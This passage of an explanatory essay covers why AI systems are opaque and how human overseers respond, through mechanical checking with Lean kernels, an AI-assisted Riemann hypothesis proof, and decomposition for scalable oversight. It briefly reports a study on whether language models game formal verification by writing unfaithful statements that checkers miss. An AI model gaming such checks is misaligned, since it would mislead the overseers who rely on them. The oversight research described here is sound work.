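# Choosing an oversight response to fit the reason an AI system is opaque

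## Three reasons an AI system can be hard to understand

An AI system is opaque when something keeps a person from understanding its output or how it produced that output. The system may do too much for anyone to follow, rely on patterns for which people have no concept, or behave reliably in a way that nobody has explained yet. A remedy for one of these problems can do nothing for another, so it helps to identify the problem before choosing a remedy.

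The overseer has to deal with the barrier. An overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to accept a system's output, or whether to correct, release or restrict the system. Radiologists who review AI-written reports, hospital compliance officers and regulators are all overseers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision up the hierarchy, or retraining or redesigning the system.

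An overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls these "epistemic access" and "causal power" and lists them among four requirements for an effective overseer. The other two are self-control, which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks, and a real wish to do the job properly. Opacity takes away epistemic access. An overseer may still have causal power, such as a working off switch, but not know when to use it.

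### Opaque outputs and opaque processes

An overseer can fail to understand what a system made, such as a proof or a plan, or how the system made it. One failure occurs without the other more often than one might expect, and the standard example is older than modern AI.

Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes how Appel and Haken proved it in 1977. They reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs (networks of points and lines), and a supercomputer then spent more than a month checking that four colours suffice for each. The resulting proof is opaque because it is far too long for any human to check step by step. But Appel and Haken understood the process that produced it, since they knew exactly what their program was doing at every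 moment. For each graph, it tried colourings just as they would have, only faster and without getting tired.

Duede and Davey then consider the opposite case. Suppose a mathematician trains a neural network to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and it has never made a mistake on graphs outside its training set. Given the 1,834 graphs, it classifies all of them as four-colourable after a minute. This output is very easy to read, but nobody can say what procedure produced it, and the only evidence that it is correct is the network's good track record. Duede and Davey therefore argue that the mathematician does not know the result in the way Appel and Haken did.

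AI systems that write long proofs can pose both problems at once. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, contrasts the four-colour program, whose steps are transparent in principle but too many to check by hand, with language models, which add an opacity of their own. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes dozens of AI-generated proofs on a website that collects mathematical problems. Many are probably correct, but in several cases the submitters have said they are not qualified to check them.

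The distinction matters because an overseer may be judging either an existing output, such as a proof or one patient's diagnosis, or a system whose future outputs nobody has seen. To decide whether to release a system, the overseer needs some understanding of its process or a very good record of tests. Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly, with a radiologist correcting a particular patient's report in real time and a system designer watching for drift over many patients and eventually retraining the model.

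### The three sources

**Complexity** makes a system opaque when each part is understandable but there are too many parts, or too many interactions between them, to follow. Suppose a railway company uses a system to draw up next year's timetable. The system makes 60,000 small decisions of the kind dispatchers make daily, such as holding one train for two minutes so that another can clear the junction. A dispatcher would understand any ten of these decisions. But the last train to the coast leaves at 22:47 because of several thousand of them, and nobody can keep that many in mind at once.

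An **alien concept** is a regularity that the system uses but that matches no concept its overseers have. Suppose a fruit grower has a system that identifies apples that will rot in storage. Internally, it computes a single quantity that tracks rot well, combining the gloss of the skin, the spacing of the pores and the angle of the stem in a way that has no name. Growers have words for bruised and overripe apples, but the apples that score high are neither. The calculation is short and simple, but growers find it hard to understand because they lack the concept.

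An **explanation is missing** when people reliably observe a behaviour but nobody can yet explain why it occurs. Suppose a water company's system predicts which pumps will fail within the week, and is right 19 times out of 20. The engineers have tried to explain its predictions by the pumps' age, bearing noise and temperature, but each theory breaks down on the next month's pumps. Nothing indicates that the true explanation would be long or need a new concept. The label is provisional because the explanation, once found, may turn out to be a long chain of ordinary steps or a pattern that needs a name.

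Alien concepts are the most contested of the three reasons. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition than the apple grower needs, covering only distinctions that a language model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. In its notation, *M* is the set of all distinctions a model represents and uses, *H* is the set of those that people can relate to their own concepts, and *X* = *M* \ *H* is the rest. A new concept is not in *X* if people can understand it through concepts they already have, as anyone who knows what a human and a fish are can understand a mermaid. An overseer has trouble with any regularity they currently have no concept for, even if it falls outside *X* because a person could learn it.

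Pierucci and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether *X* contains anything in real models. They also argue that some ways of dividing an infinite space of internal states have no description, because there are uncountably many possible divisions but only countably many finite descriptions. This is true but of limited use to an overseer, since, as they say, most such divisions are arbitrary cuts that no model uses. Real hardware also has a finite number of states. With *N* states there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible divisions, and each has a description in principle, though perhaps a hopelessly long one.

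Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger point about method. Most research on the insides of neural networks starts from a human label, such as "refusal" or "deception", and looks for something in the model that corresponds to it. This research will tend to miss anything without a label, so its failure to find alien concepts is weak evidence that there are none. Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish locating a pattern from interpreting it. Researchers might know where a pattern is in a network, measure when it is active, and change the model's behaviour by altering it, but still not know what it represents.

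### Where the idea comes from

The modern discussion of opacity began in the philosophy of science, with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every element of the process that is relevant to knowledge of its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Both kinds of opacity depend on the agent, so a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. The weaker kind also depends on the time, so a person may later come to understand a process that was opaque to them.

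Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes an earlier passage in which Humphreys describes the opposite condition, transparency. A process is transparent to people who can split it into steps that are acceptable both one by one and in combination. The steps of the railway timetable are acceptable one by one but not in combination, which is a fair description of complexity in general.

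Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, brought the study of opacity's sources to machine learning. It distinguishes secrecy by companies and states, a lack of technical literacy, and the opacity that comes from how algorithms operate at scale. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies the third as a variant of Humphreys's idea, and draws from Burrell the lesson that policy should attend to the source of the opacity.

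Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, shows what goes wrong otherwise. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker keeps the method a trade secret. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access, so forced disclosure would solve most of the problem. With the most capable current models, Rost argues, even full access to the weights and training logs leaves the overseer in difficulty. (Rost's comparison rests on six cases and one analyst's ratings, and Rost offers its patterns as hypotheses.)

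The most useful list for practical purposes comes from Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*. They name eight sources in three groups, and suggest remedies for each:

- **Architectural** sources lie in how the system is built. For *complexity*, the remedy is to simplify the system, or to give explanations that select only what is relevant. For *foreign representation*, it is to map the system's internal patterns onto human concepts, to introduce new words where no concept fits, or to approximate where translation fails. In high-stakes settings, it may be best to build a system that avoids such representations from the start.
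- **Analytical** sources lie in what the people studying the system lack. *Missing skills and background knowledge* call for education, for explanations that suit the audience, or for deferring to experts. *Missing tools* call for someone to develop the tools. *Lacking resources* call for more time, money or computing power, or for a cheaper model.
- **Socio-technical** sources lie in the arrangements around the system. *Epistemic dependence* means relying on colleagues whose work one cannot judge, and the remedy is to pool expertise and build trustworthy institutions. *Lost knowledge* afflicts businesses that still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1950s whose last generation of programmers is retiring; they can reverse-engineer the old code or replace it. *Intentional concealment* calls for legal duties to disclose, reverse engineering, open-source software or whistle-blowers.

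Mann and colleagues claim that the best strategy for making a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity. They support this with examples but do not test it. They call their work a vision paper and say that the remedies still need more detail and validation with the practitioners who would use them. The claim is plausible, and COMPAS illustrates it well, but the taxonomy alone is not evidence that any particular remedy works.

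Of the three sources, complexity appears unchanged among the eight. An alien concept corresponds to only one of the two kinds of foreign representation, the kind in which the content itself is foreign. Mann and colleagues cite research on adversarial examples as evidence for this kind. That research suggests that some systems respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people. In the other kind, a network stores a familiar concept, such as "tree", as an unfamiliar pattern across many numbers. Mann and colleagues think existing tools can deal with that.

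Missing explanation has no single counterpart but draws on missing tools, missing background knowledge and what the literature calls link opacity. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, use that term for a system that models a phenomenon well but gives scientists too little information about its causes, mechanisms or laws. Mann and colleagues regard link opacity as a product of complexity and foreign representation, so they leave it off their list of eight. There is still a good reason to keep it separate, because one of their two remedies for it is to learn more about the phenomenon. The water company's engineers may need to study pumps, and simplifying or translating the model won't replace that.

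The remaining sources of opacity, such as secrecy or a lack of money, lie in the system's surroundings, and an overseer should rule them out early. Mann and colleagues sketch a workflow for this, in which the overseer first asks whether someone is hiding how the system works, and then whether the relevant experts also find it opaque. If the experts understand it, a layperson who doesn't probably lacks skills, knowledge or tools, and the system itself may not be inherently opaque.

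### What a diagnosis rests on

A diagnosis is a judgement, with a stated probability, about which source of opacity makes the system hard to understand. Complexity is the likely source if the overseer can understand each step on its own. An alien concept is likely if a learner improves after seeing examples of it, as chess grandmasters did in a study of ideas from the chess program AlphaZero. An explanation is probably missing if no available account predicts what the system will do in new cases.

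In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 hidden algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if three conditions held: the concept behind the ranking came readily to mind, it formed a single coherent idea, and the algorithm applied it the way a person would. Participants were right 85% of the time when all three conditions held and 54% of the time when at least one failed, compared with 50% for guessing.

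The amount of computation an algorithm used was a poor guide to whether people could predict its rankings. They could predict a deep-learning model that ranked posts by severe toxicity, but not an algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation. These results match the three sources of opacity only loosely. A ranking that doesn't form one coherent idea resembles complexity, but the comma ranking was hard to predict because people don't think of commas, even though everyone has the concept. The experiment also included no case of a missing explanation, because the researchers had written the rankings themselves.

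In the study, meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no statistically significant gain, but meeting all three did. An overseer who removes one barrier and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the diagnosis was wrong, because another barrier may remain. The study also found that 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly using a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. They could do this because features of posts are correlated. For example, posts with many likes tend to have many retweets. So an explanation may be wrong even if it predicts new cases correctly, though one that fails on new cases is certainly inadequate.

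A system can also be opaque for more than one reason at once. For example, a few of the 60,000 decisions in the railway timetable might also depend on a pattern that no dispatcher has a name for. Facchini and Termine add that one form of opacity can cause another. Scientists who cannot see how a model works may be unable to give its parts a meaning, and without that meaning they cannot use the model to explain anything. A diagnosis will often be mixed or uncertain, and the choice of response has to allow for that.

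Finally, a diagnosis depends on the overseer's knowledge and tools. Facchini and Termine give the example of a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. A computer scientist finds a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) much clearer than a neural network, but the biologist may find both equally opaque because neither shows how the mutations lead to the disease. When the overseer changes or gets better tools, someone should repeat the diagnosis.

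| Source | First response | What the response should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Break the work or the model into parts | The overseer can judge each part, and has grounds to trust the way they combine |
| Alien concept | Teach the concept through examples, or translate it into words | The overseer can recognise the pattern in new cases |
| Missing explanation | Do research to find the explanation, and limit use in the meantime | Someone has an account that predicts new cases; until then, the system does only what its tested behaviour supports |

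## Deciding whether the overseer needs to understand or only to check

Whatever makes the system opaque, the overseer should first write down the decision they have to make and ask what would settle it. The decision should be specific, such as whether to print the system's timetable on Monday, because nothing could settle a question as vague as whether the system is trustworthy. The overseer may be able to decide about printing without knowing how the system drew up the timetable, in which case they can deal with the source of the opacity later.

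Sometimes a mechanical check is enough, meaning a test of the output that doesn't require understanding how the system produced it. A short program can confirm that the railway timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of single track at once, even though no dispatcher can follow the 60,000 decisions behind it. In other cases the overseer can observe the outcome, as when the water company waits a week to see whether a pump fails.

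Either way, the evidence settles only the question the overseer asked. The track program doesn't check whether 22:47 is too early for the last train to the coast, so a clean result shouldn't reassure the railway's managers if that is their worry.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the size of the code as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis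 mean for mathematics?* puts it at 250,000 pages. Someone who checked a page every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would need about 20 working years.

Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof either. Binayak Dasgupta reports in the Hindustan Times that Alpöge admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Nobody can yet say whether the proof is a long chain of ordinary steps or contains an idea that has no name. But anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true doesn't need to settle that question.

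The day after the announcement, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof as correct. They could do this so fast because nobody has to trust the automation that people and AI models use to write Lean proofs. The automation must produce a fully spelled-out proof, in which each step follows from earlier steps or from axioms by one of a fixed set of logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks that proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If Claude makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. Mathematicians can therefore rely on one small program that people are able to inspect, instead of having to trust 17 million lines that people can't inspect.

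The kernel could have a bug, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs before. The remedy is to run several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did this and published his records. According to HeadTopics, the checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in a little over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, although Sutherland first had to raise a limit on computing steps for five of them.

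If three checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting this proof, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three would wrongly accept it would be one in a billion. Real checkers aren't fully independent, because two programmers can misread the same logical rule in the same way. But Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

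Unlike Appel and Haken with their four-colour program, Alpöge can't say exactly what Claude was doing. But the people who ran the checkers know what a checker does, and the case for the theorem depends on that.

### What the check leaves to people

Understanding AI, a newsletter, concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That is right as long as the code proves the intended statement. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the one they meant.

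The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. If a file defined "trivial" so loosely that it covered every zero whose real part is not ½, the statement would be true by definition. The kernel would accept a very short proof of it, and mathematicians would learn nothing about the primes.

Alpöge's proof is safe from this because other people wrote its statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland confirmed that the new proof targets Mathlib's statement and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis itself. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements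 known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a test likely to expose a subtly wrong definition.

In much AI-written formal mathematics, the model writes the statement as well as the proof. *Beyond Compilation*, a 2026 paper on translating statements into Lean, lists errors that can remain even when Lean accepts the code: a dropped hypothesis, a changed domain, or a conclusion that is weaker or stronger than the original. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems and found no systematic exploitation of Lean's failure to catch such errors. This is only partly reassuring, because the paper also found that current detection methods miss some kinds of unfaithful translation.

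The obvious remedy is for a person to compare each statement with its source. *M2F* (2026) describes a system for formalising textbooks and papers. A human expert compared every theorem the system would be asked to prove with the original passage, and accepted it only if the mathematical content was the same. In the textbooks, none of the statements needed editing. AI reviewers were allowed to help sort the statements but not to approve them, because they may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the statements. That rule seems sensible for any overseer considering using one model to check the meaning of another's output.

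#### When the code and the paper differ

Even a correct formal proof of a correct statement doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem, which is true, is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the code. Someone who heard only that the proof had passed would have concluded that the faulty argument was correct.

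Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and reaches its bound by a different route. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, but has to check the four-derivative bound separately before reusing it.

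Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their proof concerns a single procedure that would have to work on every possible text, and a person can read one short statement carefully without such a procedure.

Sometimes the code matches the claim, but people disagree about whether the claim answers the question. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists as a well-defined object. It described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the physicist Peter Woit objects that the official problem description excludes such a weak existence proof unless it comes with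 further results, such as a "mass gap". Running the kernel again can't resolve this disagreement, so people have to read the prize problem and decide what it requires.

An overseer should fix the statement before the system starts work, and have someone other than the system write it. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends "challenge files", which give everyone a clear target and let a program confirm that the finished proof meets it. Statements outside mathematics need the same care. If the railway's track program treats each train as a single point, it will pass a timetable in which the back half of a long train is still blocking the junction.

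### Why one checked answer says nothing about the next

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the Riemann announcement, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

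OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Lean's kernel catches a sign error that breaks an argument, because the next step no longer follows.

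OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts, making changes that ranged from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The article also shows how slow it is for mathematicians to review the manuscripts themselves. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which was verified in Lean.

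The same model wrote the verified manuscripts and the withdrawn ones, mostly from a single prompt, so no number of verified proofs made it safe to accept the next unverified one. The kernel's verdict depends only on the proof, not on who or what wrote it. Mathematicians can therefore use a system they don't trust, but they learn little about the system from the verdict.

Published successes are also a selection from a larger set of attempts. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI set the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI posted results on roughly 9% of them. Someone who read only the manuscripts wouldn't know this. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed, and an overseer should ask for the same thing. Unlike a set of checked successes, a record of every attempt is evidence about a system, within the statistical limits that apply to any test of behaviour.

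An overseer who can check every output before anyone uses it may never need to trust the system. But an overseer needs evidence about the system itself to decide whether to release it where nobody will check its outputs.

### When outcomes are enough

As Dasgupta points out, medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. In such fields, an overseer may still be able to rely on observing outcomes instead of understanding. This works best when results come quickly, many cases are similar, and people can undo the harm from a mistake.

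At the water company, for example, the engineers learn within a week whether a prediction about a pump was right. If the system makes 40 predictions a week and is right 19 times out of 20, they will see about two errors. If its accuracy fell to 16 out of 20, they would see about eight, and would probably notice the drop within a month. Each error leads to an unnecessary inspection or a few hours on the standby pump.

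| Decision | When the outcome is known | Similar cases | Cost of an error | Is watching outcomes enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pumps to inspect this week | Within a week | Dozens a week | An inspection, or a switch to the standby pump | Yes |
| Which apples to put in storage | After several months | Thousands a season | Some spoiled crates | Yes, after a trial season |
| Whether the system may shut down a city's pumps by itself | Within minutes | Few | Homes and hospitals without water | No, though a trial at one station with a standby pump may be |
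| Whether a dam needs reinforcing | Perhaps after decades | One | Deaths downstream | No |

The dam fails every condition, so the overseer needs either a mechanical check, such as an independent calculation of the load on the wall, or an explanation that engineers can assess.

Acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence of whether it was right. If the water company replaces every pump the system flags, the engineers never find out which of those pumps would have failed, and the system could raise false alarms for years without anyone noticing. To check its predictions, they need to leave a few flagged pumps running at stations that have a standby. Doctors often can't do this kind of check, because they would have to leave patients untreated to see whether the diagnosis was right.

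People also have to be able to recognise whether an outcome is good or bad. On a fuzzy task, such as writing a housing policy, reasonable experts may disagree about success even after seeing the results, and neither checking with a program nor waiting longer will settle the disagreement.

### Is a proof that nobody understands good enough?

Mathematicians disagree sharply about whether a proof must be understood or only checked. In a *New York Times* interview reported by the Hindustan Times, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Eugenia Cheng, quoted by The Week, doesn't consider the proof mathematics at all, and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of mathematicians' shared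 values, holds that proofs give understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty, so by its standard a proof that gives only certainty is incomplete.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, although he tells his students that understanding is the goal. Borrowing another mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and had never claimed to have written it in the traditional way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. Alpöge admits that the code "is full of garbage". He has promised to write the argument out properly, and expects most of it to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

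The two sides disagree much less about whether the theorem is true. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. Almost nobody had doubted it, and many had already proved results that assumed it. Alpöge's proof is good enough to secure those results.

A proof that has been checked but not understood is much less useful to anyone who wants to go further. The proof also covers the related Dirichlet L-functions, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that it doesn't automatically extend to wider classes. Someone who understood the argument could see whether it might be adapted to those classes, while someone who didn't could only ask an AI model for another proof and check that one too. An overseer whose requirements keep changing also needs to understand. A railway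 that redraws its timetable once a year can easily check each new one, but dispatchers who must rearrange the trains themselves whenever a signal fails need to know why the trains run as they do.

### What European law asks overseers to understand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when something is going wrong, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and they don't include knowing how a neural network reached a particular result. But an overseer who has only checked individual outputs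 would fall short, because understanding a system's limitations means knowing where it is likely to fail. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments delay it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

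## If the cause is complexity: breaking the work or the model into parts

When a system is opaque because there is too much to follow, the obvious response is decomposition, or splitting a task, an output or a model into parts that people can judge separately and then combine. This suits the railway timetable, where the only difficulty is the number of decisions. It would help the fruit grower little, because the calculation is already short and its result would still have no name after being split up.

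An overseer can break either the system's output or the system itself into parts. Splitting the output doesn't require access to the model's internals, so most overseers should try that first.

### How to split an output

Suppose the railway's managers want to know whether the new timetable can absorb an ordinary delay. The answer takes a dispatcher's judgement, and no dispatcher can judge 60,000 decisions at once. The managers could proceed like this:

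1. Choose where to cut. Good places are those that few things cross. The managers might divide the network into 300 areas of about 200 decisions each, with boundaries on quiet stretches of track and not at busy junctions.
2. State what each part must deliver. The managers decide that a train entering an area up to five minutes late must leave it no more than five minutes late.
3. Judge the parts. A dispatcher reads the 200 decisions for one area and says whether the area meets that standard.
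4. Check the joins. A train that leaves one area at 22:31 has to enter the next at 22:31, and two areas cannot both count on the same spare locomotive.
5. Combine the verdicts by a rule chosen in advance. Here, the timetable passes only if every area and every join passes.

If everything passes, a five-minute delay can cross the whole network without growing, and the managers can know this without anyone studying the whole network. The method depends mainly on the written standard. Without it, 300 dispatchers would each report that their area looked reasonable, and the managers couldn't combine those reports into a conclusion about the network.

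Some tasks split far better than others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) with teams of agents on the same computing budget, across 260 set-ups. On financial analysis, which splits into fairly separate parts, the best team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game, where each move constrains later ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The study measured how well agents did the work, not how well people could oversee it, but splitting a task probably affects oversight for the same reason, because whoever works on one part sees less of the rest.

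The same study gives a reason to check results where the parts are joined. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams where nobody checked the agents' results before combining them, compared with 4.4-fold where a coordinating agent checked them first.

A join check can also help find the faulty part. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The third step mistakenly writes 2*k* + 2*j* as 2(*k* + *j* + 1) instead of 2(*k* + *j*). The fourth step follows from the third, and the conclusion happens to be true. One checker examines each step, and further checkers test whether groups of steps fit together. When a group passes, all of its steps are cleared at once. When a group fails, the overseer knows only that something in it is wrong until other checks clear the rest, so it helps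 if the groups overlap. Here, both groups that contain the third step fail, and the group without it passes. The paper's mathematics assumes that a checker may fail to answer but never passes a wrong step, and real checkers are not that reliable.

### From amplification to book summaries

AI safety researchers adopted decomposition as a form of scalable oversight, the set of methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system's work. Later work followed the pattern of two proposals from 2018. In iterated amplification, from Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI model. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses it to help with harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, models help a person evaluate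 work. Someone judging a long report might have one model check its statistics and another check its sources. The person's verdicts then train the next model, which can help evaluate harder work.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried these ideas on whole novels. A program cut each book into chunks, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each chunk. The model then summarised the summaries, repeating this until one remained. It was also given its summaries of earlier passages for context. People trained it by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it was summarising, which could itself be a set of summaries, so they never had to read the book. If they had read whole books, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

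Two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the model's summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some written by people, but its average was well below the human average. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors from every level carried through to the final summary. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and a current model that can read a whole novel at once would surely do better, but the errors accumulate because of the method as well as the model.

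*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates how much is lost at each level of agents, using records of AI agents doing research online. When a search returned exactly one result, the agent's next message used it 57% of the time. In a second set of records, about one instruction in sixteen from one agent to another led to work that missed the point, though this estimate rests mostly on one agent framework. Multiplying the 57% by the share of instructions that did not fail this way, the study concludes that two levels of agents carry forward about 54% of what a single agent would, and three levels about 29%.

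These figures probably overstate how much important information is lost, since an agent may ignore a search result because it is useless. The study also finds that having levels helps, because an error in a lower agent's notes can disappear with those notes, while an error that reaches the top agent stays. It recommends two or three levels. The practical lesson for an overseer is to keep the tree shallow and the original material available. Wu and colleagues, for example, could trace a single claim in a book summary back to the passage it came from.

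### How errors add up

Suppose one area of the timetable contains 200 decisions, and the system has a 0.5% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole area is right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. If a checker finds and corrects 90% of the errors, the error rate per decision falls to 0.05%, and that chance rises to 0.9995²⁰⁰, or 90%.

A second checker of the same quality raises this to 99% if it misses different errors. But some errors may get past every checker. Dispatchers who have the same training and have never worked a freight line may all approve a schedule that no freight driver could keep. If a fifth of all errors are like this, adding checkers can't reduce the error rate below 0.1% per decision, or raise the chance that the area is right above 82% (0.999²⁰⁰).

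| Number of checks, each catching 90% of the errors it could catch | Area wholly right, if checkers can catch every kind of error | Area wholly right, if a fifth of errors escape every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 90% | 76% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 82% |

The third check in the last column adds almost nothing, so an overseer who can fund one more check should use a different kind of checker.

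The figures get much worse for the whole timetable. After one ordinary check, about 30 of the 60,000 decisions would still be wrong, and even after three there would be a one-in-four chance of at least one error. Unlike a proof, which can't contain even one error, a railway can keep running with thirty poor decisions and fix them as they come to light.

Real errors are rarely independent, as *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out for AI agents that work out value-added tax. An agent that misclassifies a sale at the start is likely to get the country, the rate and the exemptions wrong too. Multiplying the steps' accuracies underestimates how many cases come out entirely right if errors are concentrated in the same few hard cases, but can overestimate it if handovers between agents add errors of their own.

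### A million steps, and a few hundred

Decomposition's most striking success so far is on a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, completed all of them without a mistake.

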